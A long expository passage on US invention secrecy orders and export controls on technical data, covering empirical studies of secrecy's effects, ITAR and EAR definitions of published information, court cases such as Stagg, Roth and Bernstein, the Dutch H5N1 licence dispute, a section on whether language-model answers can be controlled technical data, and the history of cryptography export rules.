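2. They matched these patents with ordinary ones from the same field and filing year, drawn from the work of examiners who had also handled secret applications. This gave matches for 1,941 of the secret patents.
3. They listed the antecedents of both groups and matched those as well, by field, filing year and whether the owner was American or foreign. Each pair also had to have exactly the same number of citations up to the year of the secrecy order.

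The result was 1,313 antecedents of secret patents and 3,176 controls. The last condition in step 3 means the two groups looked equally promising until one lost a successor to secrecy.

The main estimate uses only the 505 antecedents tied to orders that lasted more than three years, with 1,244 controls. At that time the Patent Office did not publish an application until it granted the patent, typically after about two years, so a short order hid little that would otherwise have been public.

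While the orders were in force, the antecedents of secret patents received an average of 2.33 citations, compared with 3.72 for the controls. After adjusting for other differences, de Rassenfosse and colleagues put the gap at 1.35 citations. They call this a fall of about 40%, which is the gap divided by the average for both groups combined. The fall is 36% when measured against the controls alone and 29% in a statistical model better suited to counts, so about a third is a safer summary.

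The line of research did not recover after the government released the secret patents, because inventors who had moved to other work did not return. Over the next five years, the earlier patents that the secret ones built on gained another 1.34 citations on average, compared with 2.51 for the controls.

Several checks support the result. Orders that lasted less than a year had no detectable effect, as one would expect if delay is the cause. The fall appears in counts of patents with similar text as well as in citations. It is larger among inventors who were not Pentagon contractors, and it also appears in fields where the Patent Office had imposed no orders. These last two findings count against the possibility that defence contractors learned to avoid patenting in sensitive fields, which would reduce citations without reducing invention.

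The effect also varied with distance. De Rassenfosse and colleagues found no clear effect on inventors within 500 kilometres of the antecedent's owner, but a clear fall among those farther away. Inventors nearby may have learned through personal contact, as the laser builders in Collins's study did, or may already have been working on the same problems. Either way, secrecy seems to have most hindered people who depended on the written record.

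The study includes only orders that the government has lifted, so it cannot measure the effect of those still in force, which may cover the most sensitive inventions. It also cannot separate the loss caused by withholding the patent document from the loss caused by stopping the inventor's talks, articles and sales. Citations are an imperfect measure of how knowledge spreads because patent examiners added many of them, especially in the earlier period. A citation therefore shows that two inventions are related, but not that the later inventor had read about the earlier one.

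### Whether the secrets stayed secret

Gross tested this by tracking the use of words from patent titles. He listed 1,143 word stems (a stem groups forms of one word, such as singular and plural) that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war, nearly 100 of them from secret patents. He then traced how often each stem appeared between 1935 and 1955 in the full text of open patents and in Google's collection of scanned books. Words from secret patents followed the same trend as the others until 1945, then became much more common and stayed so. Words from applications that the agencies had reviewed but not restricted showed no such jump in the books, but they did increase somewhat in the patent text, so the comparison there is less clear. Gross concludes that the policy appears to have worked as intended.

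The test shows that the technology stayed out of general discussion during the war, but it is much weaker evidence that secrecy orders were the reason. Military classification and wartime censorship also restricted what people could print, and both eased at about the same time as the orders. Most orders lapsed only on 30 November 1945, so a book dated 1945 had probably gone to press while they were still in force, though agencies had lifted some orders earlier that year. If the rise began in 1945, the end of the war probably explains part of it.

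Some of the words were never secret. Gross gives "radar", "fission" and "penicillin" as examples, but Alexander Fleming had named penicillin in a journal article in 1929, and physicists were writing openly about nuclear fission in 1939. More people began writing about these subjects in 1945, partly because of the atomic bombs and the arrival of penicillin in ordinary pharmacies. A word count measures how widely people discussed a subject, not whether a specialist could already have found the important facts.

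It also cannot show what an adversary knew. Soviet spies obtained details of the atomic bomb from inside Los Alamos while American books contained almost nothing about it, and Germany had developed its own radar before the war. The modern study by de Rassenfosse and colleagues does not show this either, because it excludes foreign citations. They conclude that the Act makes secret technology less visible, but they mostly measured its visibility to other American inventors, who were not the people the government was trying to keep it from.

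The two studies therefore measure the harm from secrecy better than its benefit. An order that keeps a new technique out of print keeps it both from an enemy who relies on published work and from an engineer at home who would have improved it. The total loss to the country is uncertain. The fields with the most wartime orders grew faster than others both before and after the war. Gross says this may mean the overall damage was limited, but he had no clean comparison group to test it.

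In August 1945, when the officials who ran the wartime programme met and agreed to lift its secrecy orders, several agencies feared that a peacetime version would slow technical progress and lead inventors to hide their work. In 2012, the Patent Office asked for comments on extending secrecy orders to inventions that mattered to the economy rather than to defence. Industry groups answered that this would deprive inventors of technical information and push research out of the patent system.

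## Export rules on technical data and their exception for published information

Export rules cover whole fields of information in advance, whereas a secrecy order covers a single invention and only after someone has applied for a patent. The State Department's export rules, the ITAR, may require the engineer with the radar-absorbing coating to get a licence before she explains it to a colleague from Brazil, even if she hasn't filed a patent application. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, much heavier penalties than those for violating a secrecy order.

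Whether she needs the licence depends on what the coating is for, how much she would reveal, how public the information already is and who is listening.

### From a list to a licence

The engineer has to start with the product before turning to the information about it. The State Department keeps the US Munitions List, which has 21 categories of "defense articles", from firearms to spacecraft. Almost everything else falls under the Commerce Department's rules, the EAR, which have their own list. If she cannot tell which rules apply, she can ask the State Department for a ruling. Congress barred courts from reviewing what is on the Munitions List, so a judge cannot take her coating off it.

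If the coating is on the Munitions List, she next asks whether what she wants to say is technical data. The definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical data* section, has four parts:

- information required to design, develop, make, assemble, operate, repair, test, maintain or modify a defense article, including blueprints, photographs and instructions
- classified information about defense articles and about certain military items on the Commerce list
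- information covered by an invention secrecy order
- software directly related to defense articles

The definition excludes principles commonly taught in schools and universities, basic marketing descriptions, and anything in the "public domain", the ITAR's term for published information. So the engineer can explain why some materials absorb radio waves and say that her coating does.

Information covered by a secrecy order counts as technical data even if the invention is not on the Munitions List. But the exclusion for published information applies to all four parts of the definition. If the engineer had published her recipe before the order arrived, the order would not bring it under the ITAR, though it would still forbid her to tell anyone else.

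The EAR use the word "technology" instead of "technical data" and define "required" narrowly, as only the portion of the information that is "peculiarly responsible" for the performance, characteristics or functions that put the product on the list. If the coating were on the Commerce list because of how much radar energy it absorbs, the mixing ratio that produces the absorption would count, but instructions for cleaning the spray gun would not. The ITAR also use the word "required", but the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), a proposal to rewrite several definitions, acknowledged that the ITAR had never defined the term. The department proposed to borrow the Commerce definition. In its example, any information peculiar to making an aircraft a bomber would count, however minor.

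### Two versions of the exception

The two sets of rules define published information differently. The ITAR list eight channels, which Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* reproduces. Information is in the public domain if it is published and generally accessible through one of them:

- newsstands and bookstores
- subscriptions open to anyone
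- second-class mail
- public libraries
- patents
- open conferences in the United States
- public release in any form after government approval
- fundamental research at accredited American universities

The EAR have a general test instead. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Published* section, unclassified information is free once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The channels that follow are only examples. They include public websites, and also manuscripts that an author sends to a journal's editors or reviewers with the intention of publishing. (The EAR keep control of some published encryption software and of ready-to-use files for making guns.)

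| | ITAR | EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Test for published information | Eight listed channels | Public availability without restrictions on passing it on |
| Public website | Not on the list | Named as an example |
| Manuscript under review at a journal | Not on the list | Exempt if the author intends to publish |
| Fundamental research | At accredited US universities | No limit to universities |
| Citizenship that counts for a foreign listener | Every citizenship, past and present | The most recent |

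Fundamental research needs its own rule because scientists talk to each other long before they publish. Both sets of rules define it as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The exemption depends on the researchers remaining free to publish. The Commerce version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Published* (2024), lets a company that sponsors the work check a manuscript for its own trade secrets or delay it briefly to protect a patent. If the researchers agree to keep the results confidential, the results lose the exemption until the restriction ends. The exemption also does not cover controlled information that researchers receive in order to do the work.

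Because of the exception for published information, a laboratory that publishes all its results can employ foreign students on a project without a licence for those results, but it may need one if it does not publish them.

### Deemed exports

Information can count as exported without leaving the country. If an engineer in Ohio shares controlled technical data about a coating with a Brazilian colleague there, the ITAR treat the conversation as an export to Brazil. This is called a deemed export, and the EAR have the same rule. The rule does not apply when the person receiving the information is a US citizen, a permanent resident or someone with certain other immigration statuses.

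The release can be a conversation, a document or a look at the object, if the look reveals technical data. A look that reveals only its size or weight is not enough. In the rule that set out the current approach, *International Traffic in Arms* (2016), the State Department said that giving a foreign person physical access to technical data is not in itself an export. If that person then reads the data, an export has occurred, and whoever gave the access is responsible.

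The two departments count nationality differently. Suppose the colleague was born an Iranian citizen and later became Brazilian. Under the EAR, the engineer considers only his most recent citizenship or permanent residence. Under the ITAR, she must treat the conversation as an export to Iran as well. One commenter on the 2015 proposal asked the State Department to adopt the Commerce Department's approach. The State Department refused in its 2016 rule, saying that the ITAR are meant to control fewer, more sensitive items more strictly.

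### Who may make information public

Both exceptions cover information that is already public, but someone has to publish it first. Suppose the coating is on the Munitions List, nobody has published it, and the engineer wants to describe it at an open conference in Chicago with foreign researchers in the room. Open conferences are one of the eight channels the ITAR lists. On one reading, the talk itself puts the coating in the public domain, so she needs no licence. On the other, the coating is still technical data when she begins to speak, so describing it to the foreign researchers is an unlicensed export. The wording gives some support to the first reading, because only one of the eight channels mentions government approval, and that condition would be pointless if all eight required it.

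The State Department held the second view and in June 2015 tried to write it into the rules. Under its proposal, technical data would not be in the public domain if someone had made it public without permission. Permission could come from the State Department, the Pentagon's Office of Security Review, the agency that had contracted for the work, or another official with the authority to give it. Posting technical data on the internet without permission would violate the rules even if the person posting it did not know any foreigner would read it.

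Under the proposal, people who repeated the information would also have broken the rules, but only if they knew that the original release was unauthorised. The government could have made sure they knew by telling them. The notice that an inventor under a secrecy order must send to Americans who heard about the invention has much the same effect.

In other respects the proposal was more permissive than the existing rules. It would have replaced the eight channels with a general test like Commerce's, counted public websites and journal submissions as publication, and extended the research exemption to government-funded work outside universities. Fundamental research would not have needed approval.

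The department maintained that the approval requirement was "not new" and only made an existing rule more explicit. Stagg, P.C. (2017), a New York law firm that took the dispute to court, argued that the ITAR had once required a licence before publication and that the government was ignoring that requirement's repeal. The NRA (2015), the American gun owners' association, also objected, on behalf of people who discuss the technical side of firearms and ammunition. It called the proposal an unconstitutional prior restraint and quoted Justice Department memoranda dating back to the 1970s that had warned the State Department against such a broad requirement. Two Republican senators, Grassley and Johnson (2015), wrote to the Secretary of State that the proposal appeared to act as a prior restraint.

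Three associations of research universities also objected to a different part of the text. In a joint letter, they complained that research would lose its exemption if a company could review it for proprietary information before publication (AAU, APLU and COGR, 2015). They feared this would stifle joint work with industry and asked the department to follow the more lenient Commerce rule.

The State Department's case rested on a real gap in the rules. If all public information is exempt, a person who leaks a weapon design can free everyone else to share it. Government lawyers also told an appeals court in 2016 that republishing information can increase the danger even when it is already available somewhere, such as when someone puts material from an obscure journal on the internet. Information that few people have seen does become more useful when it is easier to find. But a rule aimed at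 leaks did not have to cover engineers who wanted to publish their own unclassified work.

In June 2016 the department issued the less disputed parts of the proposal as a rule. It postponed the definition of public domain and the clause on internet posting to later rulemakings, and said existing controls would stay in place until then. It never adopted the approval requirement, and the paragraph of the ITAR where it would have gone is still marked "Reserved".

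### What the courts decided about republishing

Stagg wanted to teach people about the ITAR using examples of technical data from bookstores and libraries. The government had not authorised the release of this material, and Stagg planned to combine and modify it. The firm feared prosecution because of the 2015 proposal and a 2013 notice in which the State Department had said that people can seldom combine public data for use in a defense article without creating a data set that is no longer public.

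The case ended with the Second Circuit's *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2020). The court held that information in bookstores and libraries is in the public domain whether or not the government approved its release. It gave the department's contrary view no weight because the text of the rules was clear. It then held that putting public information together does not by itself make it controlled. Neither does changing a typeface or cutting irrelevant passages. But the court said that data whose technical content has been changed "clearly would be subject" to licensing.

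The government had argued that combining public data can still create new technical data if the person combining them intends to apply the result to a defense article and has the expertise to do so. The court did not decide this, because Stagg wanted only teaching examples.

The court also did not decide whether the ITAR's licensing system is constitutional. Stagg had objected that the State Department can refuse a licence whenever it considers refusal "advisable" and that ordinary judicial review is unavailable. The court dismissed the case because the firm needed no licence for what it planned to do. As with secrecy orders, the constitutional question has proved hard to bring before a court.

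This ruling does little for the engineer in Chicago, because it covers only information that has already been published. Earlier in the case, a trial judge had refused to stop the government from requiring licences for unpublished private work, saying that stopping it would have very serious effects on national security. The EAR protect her better, because their definition of published information has no approval requirement and applies from the moment she sends a manuscript to a journal.

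The status of material found only on the internet is also uncertain under the ITAR. The trial court accepted in 2019 that a library can exist online but refused to treat the whole internet as a library. The appeals court did not address this because Stagg's complaint had mentioned only bookstores and libraries. A file on an ordinary public website may therefore count as published under the EAR and still be technical data under the ITAR.

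### The conviction of John Roth

John Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, was an expert on plasma, a gas that conducts electricity. He and a former student, Daniel Sherman, had published a paper on using plasma devices to influence airflow. In 2004 the Air Force hired Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a company in which Sherman was a principal and Roth a minority owner, to develop such devices for steering small military drones. Roth worked on the project as a consultant. The Sixth Circuit described what followed in *United States v. Roth* (2011).

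Roth proposed two of his graduate students as assistants, an American and a Chinese citizen named Xin Dai. Sherman objected to Dai, so they divided the work, with the American handling the controlled data at the company and Dai working at the university without it. That arrangement broke down, and Dai began to receive the project's weekly reports. When Dai was close to finishing his doctorate, Roth wanted to replace him with an Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, who had already had access to the test equipment.

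The university's export-control officer questioned the plan. Roth told her that the project was military but its subject was in the public domain. She concluded that the data was controlled and warned him not to take any of it on an upcoming trip to China. He went in May 2006 with a printed weekly report, more reports on a flash drive, and a laptop that held a funding proposal with controlled information from Boeing. Nobody opened the electronic files during the trip. Roth also had Dai email him a paper with project data through a Chinese professor's account.

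In 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, fifteen counts of exporting defense articles and services without a licence, and wire fraud. According to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*, he was 72 at sentencing.

On appeal, Roth argued that the data could not be technical data yet, because the next tests were to use a commercial aircraft that was not on the Munitions List. The court rejected this because the definition includes design and development, so it covers every stage of a project whose final aim is a military drone. Roth also argued that the government had to prove he knew the items were on the Munitions List. The court held that the government only had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful.

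Roth could still have been acquitted if he had honestly believed the data was public, because the trial judge told the jury that acting on a good-faith belief that the conduct was lawful was not wilful. But Roth had signed a contract acknowledging the export controls and had then ignored two warnings. In *United States v. Mak* (2012), the Ninth Circuit reviewed the case of a man convicted of trying to export a defense article to China. The jury instructions required the government to prove that the documents were not in the public domain. The appeals court approved the instructions and rejected the defendant's free-speech challenge.

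Roth's case is a poor test of the exception for published information because the weekly reports contained new, unpublished measurements from a military contract. His earlier paper was public, and anyone could discuss it with Dai. The case does show how easily an expert can confuse a public subject with public data. It also shows that the rules can make ordinary academic supervision a crime when the research is military and the student is foreign.

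### The Dutch licence for a paper on bird flu

The H5N1 case tested whether a government can require an export licence for a scientific paper. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, had shown that H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible through the air between mammals. He wanted to publish in the American journal *Science*, but the Dutch government said that sending the manuscript abroad would be an export of technology under European Union rules on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses.

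Those rules exempt information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", meaning research that is not mainly directed towards a specific practical aim. Fouchier believed his work was exempt. *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, an April 2012 article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, quoted a Dutch official who said that the government had analyzed the law in detail and concluded that the work was not exempt. Fouchier replied that he would never apply for a permit to publish a manuscript, because he did not want to set a precedent.

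He gave way within weeks and applied for the licence under protest. Otherwise he might have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The government granted the licence that April, and *Science* published the paper.

The Erasmus Medical Centre then challenged the requirement in court and lost in September 2013. *Don't let fear of bioweapons kill off science* (newscana, 2013), a commentary hostile to the ruling, describes the court's reasoning. The judges held that the work was not basic research because creating an airborne virus was a practical aim. They also held that the exemption for public information did not apply because the researchers had combined public techniques to get a new result. The commentary objects that Fouchier made the virus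 to understand it, not to use it.

On this reading, very little laboratory biology would be basic research, since most experiments aim to make or change something. The court's argument about the public domain was stronger, because a new result is not public until someone publishes it. But that argument makes the exemption useless to an author who needs permission to publish.

The American definition of fundamental research would probably have protected the paper. That definition depends on whether scientists ordinarily publish such results and whether the researchers have accepted restrictions. Work with a practical aim can still qualify.

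In 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling. It held that the lower court should not have heard the case, since the medical centre already had its licence and so had nothing to complain about. Arms Control Law dates this decision to 15 July, whereas a presentation published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2021) gives 22 June. The Dutch government took the outcome as support for its approach, but the annulment left no ruling on what counts as basic research. Fouchier would have had to refuse to apply for a licence, and risk prosecution, to get one.

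The licence requirement gave officials a chance to review the paper, but in the end it did not keep the information from anyone. Fouchier warned in CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* that the same reading would require permits for hundreds of papers a year across the European Union. He also pointed out that H7N9, another bird flu virus, was not on the EU list, so the ruling did not apply to research on it. A control based on a list of named pathogens does not cover those that officials have not yet added.

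### Three answers from a language model

Neither American definition mentions who or what produced the information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues from this that a model's answer can be technical data, just as an engineer's drawing can. It reports that the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers only straightforward questions about several categories of defense article. A specialist who used to classify items for the State Department judged the answers. Every model gave information that the ITAR would probably control in at least one category. Nobody built anything from the answers to check them, so the test doesn't show how useful they were.

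If an engineer in São Paulo asks an American company's model how to repair the cooling system of a military radar on the Munitions List, the way the definitions apply depends on where the answer came from.

**The model repeats a published manual.** If the manual is in a public library, neither set of rules restricts the answer, even if the government never approved the manual's release. If it is only on an ordinary website, the EAR would treat it as published, but the ITAR, which govern this radar, might not. If the model gets a pressure setting wrong, the answer loses its protection under the *Stagg* ruling because the technical content has changed. Yet a wrong setting is hardly "required" to repair anything, and the definitions do not deal with errors. The company would also have trouble noticing the mistake.

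**The model combines ten published papers into a repair procedure.** If it only arranges their contents in order, *Stagg* suggests that the result is still public. This weakens Just Security's argument that an answer can become controlled because it turns dispersed public information into structured guidance. But to produce a working procedure, the model usually also has to choose between papers that disagree and infer steps that all ten omit. An inferred step is unpublished technical content, so the ITAR probably control it. The EAR probably would too if the radar were on the Commerce list and the step were peculiarly responsible for its controlled performance.

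The harder case is a procedure whose steps are all published but whose selection is new. Under the government's position in *Stagg*, the procedure would be controlled if the person combining the material had the necessary expertise and meant to apply it to a defense article. A repair procedure for a military radar seems to meet the second condition. The first assumes a human expert, and neither the rules nor the court explains whether a model can have expertise, or whether the user's purpose counts as the company's. The Dutch court's treatment of public techniques that produce a new result would support control, but that ruling is foreign, was annulled and concerned a laboratory finding.

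Sending the answer to the engineer does not publish it, because both exceptions require general availability and a private reply reaches one person. The research exemption does not fit either, since the company is answering a customer and does not plan to share the result with scientists.

**The model draws on a controlled drawing that a user pasted in.** This time the user is an American technician in Texas who is entitled to have the drawing and wants it turned into written steps. The steps are technical data too, because the definition covers information in any wording. Returning them to him in Texas is not an export. Sending the drawing to a server abroad would be, and so would letting a foreign employee of the AI company read the conversation. If the company later trained a model on the conversation and that model gave the details to the engineer in São Paulo, the exception for published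 information would not apply, because nobody had published the drawing. The definitions don't settle whether model weights that hold the drawing's contents would be technical data.

They also do not settle who the exporter would be. A Just Security article treats the company that runs the model as the most defensible choice, because the company controls access and safeguards. The user in São Paulo is the recipient, so he cannot be the exporter. Civil liability for export violations does not depend on fault, so a company could be liable even if a user had tricked the model. The article does not cover open-weight models, and its argument fits them badly because their developers do not control access.

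Compliance would be difficult even with clear definitions. An expert may need hours to decide whether one document is technical data, and whether it may be shared also depends on the reader's nationality and location, which users can misstate. A company could refuse every question about aerospace, electronics and advanced manufacturing, but that would block many legitimate uses. Just Security recommends that the government concentrate on the most sensitive fields, set standards that do not require perfection, and consider whether foreign models already give the same answers. For foreign employees who use unreleased models, it suggests the access logs, screening and training that universities and defence contractors already use.

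When the article appeared in 2025, neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department had issued authoritative guidance on AI-generated technical data, and neither appears to have done so since. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a June 2026 letter from Commerce to Anthropic. The letter required a licence for exports of two models but did not settle when a particular answer is technical data.

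## Cryptography, where public research outran the controls

The Munitions List once covered most cryptography, the making of codes that keep messages secret. The ITAR therefore treated unpublished technical data about a cipher machine much like data about a missile. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had few rivals in the field until the 1970s, when university researchers began to publish their own ideas.

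The House Committee on Government Operations investigated secrecy orders in 1980 and also looked at cryptography. It recorded the NSA's fears that foreign governments might learn from public research that their codes were weak and switch to better ones, or might find in it the principles on which American code machines relied. Such machines stay in service for a long time. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that some equipment then in use dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the NSA was working on codes meant to last until 2030.

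### A secret that fits in a paragraph

Two people who use a traditional cipher must agree on a secret key before they can exchange messages. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way around this, called public-key cryptography. Each person has a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the owner of the private key can decrypt it.

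The next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical method, known as RSA, which Landau, in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, explains. With very small numbers, it works like this:

1. The recipient picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. She publishes 33 and a second number, 3.
2. To send her the message "4", the sender raises 4 to the power 3, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
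3. The recipient raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33 and again takes the remainder. It is 4.

The 7 is her private key. Because she knows the two primes, she can calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and then find 7, since 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. An eavesdropper would first have to factor 33. That is easy, but no published method lets an ordinary computer factor the product in a reasonable time when the primes are more than 300 digits long.

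Real systems need extra precautions, but a competent programmer can turn this description into working software. Nobody in Collins's study had built a working TEA laser from a written account alone. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, told the House committee that in his field "very often there is little difference between theory and application".

### The 1977 letter

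In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the engineering society that had published Diffie and Hellman's paper. He complained that the society had been "publishing and exporting" articles on a subject covered by the ITAR, and warned that it and its authors might face prosecution. Hellman and two Stanford graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present new work at a conference at Cornell that October, and Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer whether they could go ahead (Corrigan-Gibbs 2014).

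The lawyer concluded that publishing was legal but could not be sure that a court would agree. He said Stanford would defend Hellman but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. He advised against letting the students speak, partly because they weren't university employees and because a long court case would do more damage to someone starting a career. Merkle and Pohlig at first wanted to present anyway, but after talking to their families, they stood on the stage while Hellman gave their papers.

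The government took no action. Meyer had given only a home address, but reporters at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had written on his own initiative.

The legal threat was weaker than it looked. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that the ITAR were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas that private researchers had developed. It thought a system of review before publication might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. The NSA disagreed with this opinion. The government kept the opinion confidential until the House committee released it in February 1980, so for almost two years researchers deciding whether to publish knew Meyer's reading of the law but not the Justice Department's.

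### Two secrecy orders

The NSA itself used the patent system. On 21 April 1978 Davida received a secrecy order on a device he had invented to protect computer data. Around the same time, the Patent Office imposed one on the Phasorphone, an inexpensive voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and his partners wanted to sell to telephone and radio users.

Davida learned of his secrecy order in a telephone call, with several students in the room. He had already put some of the material in a grant proposal, and his department may have sent his technical report to anyone who asked for it. He was supposed to name the people who had received it, and worried that he would have to prove he had not leaked his own work.

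His chancellor protested to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which had funded the research, and newspapers across the country covered the dispute. The Patent Office lifted the order in June. Nicolai accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy, and the order on his invention ended in October. The Phasorphone's inventors received their patent in 1980.

Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, said that a mid-level official had requested the Davida order even though the material had already appeared in the open literature. He said the agency's reviewers had disagreed about the Phasorphone, and that he had personally chosen secrecy because he thought the agency should err on the side of national security when in doubt. He also complained that the inventors' publicists had used the order to advertise the scrambler as good enough to worry the NSA.

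Inman then required a board of senior staff to agree before the NSA requested a secrecy order. The agency also dropped many old orders, 62 in a single year. By 1980 it had only seven in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old.

This did not prevent a similar mistake elsewhere in the government. In July 1986 Shamir and two colleagues at Israel's Weizmann Institute applied for a US patent on a way to prove one's identity without revealing anything an eavesdropper could reuse. The application mentioned possible military uses, so the Patent Office sent it to the defence agencies. In January 1987, three days before the six-month deadline, the Army obtained a secrecy order. By then the inventors had described the method in Israel, Europe and the United States, including at a major mathematics congress. They were Israelis and had done the work in Israel with Israeli money. Landau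 reports that colleagues and a *New York Times* reporter took up their case, and that the NSA appears to have helped get the order lifted.

### Control through research grants

The NSA also tried to influence research before it began. In April 1977 two NSA officials told the NSF that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all cryptographic work. NSF staff had looked into this earlier and been told that no such directive applied to research. They agreed to send the NSA grant proposals for technical comment but kept control of funding decisions.

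Rivest submitted one of the proposals. The NSA raised no objection, and he used the grant to develop RSA. Corrigan-Gibbs quotes a complaint in an internal NSA history that his wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Reviewers have to guess from a proposal what the research will find, and the NSA's reviewers guessed wrong even though they were among the best informed in the world.

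In 1980 the NSA offered to fund part of Adleman's next project. Adleman refused because he feared the agency would classify the results. The NSF funded him that December, on condition that he let it review any potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days before publication. MIT objected to the same condition in Rivest's next grant and negotiated different wording.

### Voluntary review before publication

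Inman had first wanted a law resembling the Atomic Energy Act that would let the government restrict private cryptographic work. The NSA's history calls the bill "dead on arrival", because Congress and the Carter administration both wanted less Pentagon control over trade and research. He then proposed talks with the universities. The American Council on Education, an association of colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group at the NSA's request, and the group first met in March 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators, the NSA's general counsel and Davida.

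The members had no security clearances. The NSA's lawyer asked them to accept on faith, at least provisionally, that published research could endanger national security. They voted 7 to 1 on that basis to consider some form of prior restraint, but rejected a compulsory system, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary.

Under the voluntary system they recommended, an author would send a paper to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and, as far as secrecy allowed, explain any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director would choose two of its members, and the President's science adviser would choose the other three. Neither the author nor the journal would have to take part or follow the advice.

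Davida dissented, arguing that nobody could separate basic research from its applications and that a voluntary system might lead to a compulsory one. He also thought private companies' weak defences against electronic spying were the greater danger to the country.

By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the system. The NSA considered two of them sensitive, and Wallerstein reports that it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might get past it. Since participation was voluntary, an author with an important result could publish without review.

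Accounts differ on how long the system lasted. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it ran for about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent long-term chilling effect. The system may have remained formally in effect after most authors had stopped using it. The conditions that made it workable were certainly disappearing. In 1982 only a few dozen researchers worked in the field, they published fewer than 100 papers a year, and one agency had the skill to judge them all. Wallerstein doubted that other sciences offered the same conditions.

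### The same code in a book and on a disk

By the 1990s the dispute had moved from papers to software. The government tried to limit the strength of exported encryption products, which depends partly on key length. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. Most products with keys longer than 40 bits stayed on the Munitions List, while Americans could buy much stronger ones at home.

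The government's standard for commercial use, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), had a 56-bit key. Corrigan-Gibbs cites declassified documents showing that the NSA had pressed IBM, which designed DES, to cut the key from 64 bits to 48 before the two settled on 56. In 1993 the White House offered another compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let the authorities recover the key. Nearly all the written comments opposed the plan, but the government adopted it as a voluntary standard.

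In 1994, the engineer Phil Karn tested the export rules with Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which printed the source code of several ciphers. Karn asked the State Department whether he could export the book, and the department said that it was in the public domain. He then asked about a floppy disk with the same code. The department ruled that the disk was a defense article, reasoning that it held each program in a separate file that a user could easily turn into working software.

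The distinction between printed and electronic code had some basis, since typing a long program from a page is slow and a single mistake can ruin it. But it was only a small obstacle to an adversary. In 1997 the company behind PGP, a popular encryption program, exported its source code as printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

Karn sued. In *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1996), a federal judge ruled that he could not review whether the disk belonged on the Munitions List, because Congress had barred such review. He assumed that source code was speech but upheld the control because it targeted what the software did rather than the ideas it expressed. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the rules had changed, and it ended without a decision on Karn's appeal.

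### Whether source code is speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote a short program called Snuffle. It turned a hash function, a tool for checking whether data has changed, into a cipher. The government did not restrict exports of hash functions, so Bernstein had shown how easily someone could convert an unrestricted tool into a controlled one. When he asked to publish Snuffle in 1992, the State Department told him he needed a licence.

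Bernstein sued in 1995 and won in the trial court. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel agreed by two votes to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no proper review by a court. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules first and the rehearing never took place.

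Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing such code but needed a licence to post most of the programs. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that code mainly does things rather than expresses ideas. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed the ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it said that courts should also consider what the code can do, and that national security might still justify restrictions. It sent the case back to the trial judge to consider under the new export rules.

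None of the three cases produced a lasting ruling that the encryption controls were unconstitutional. Judges have continued to argue about when code counts as speech, including in the Third Circuit's 2026 ruling on printable gun files.

### The relaxation and the rule that survives

President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's export rules to the Commerce Department's at the end of 1996. The limits then loosened in stages.

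| Date | What exporters could do |
|---|---|
| Before the change | Export most products with keys of up to 40 bits without a State Department licence |
| December 1996 | Export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys |
| December 1998 | Export 56-bit products to most countries after one government review, without that promise |
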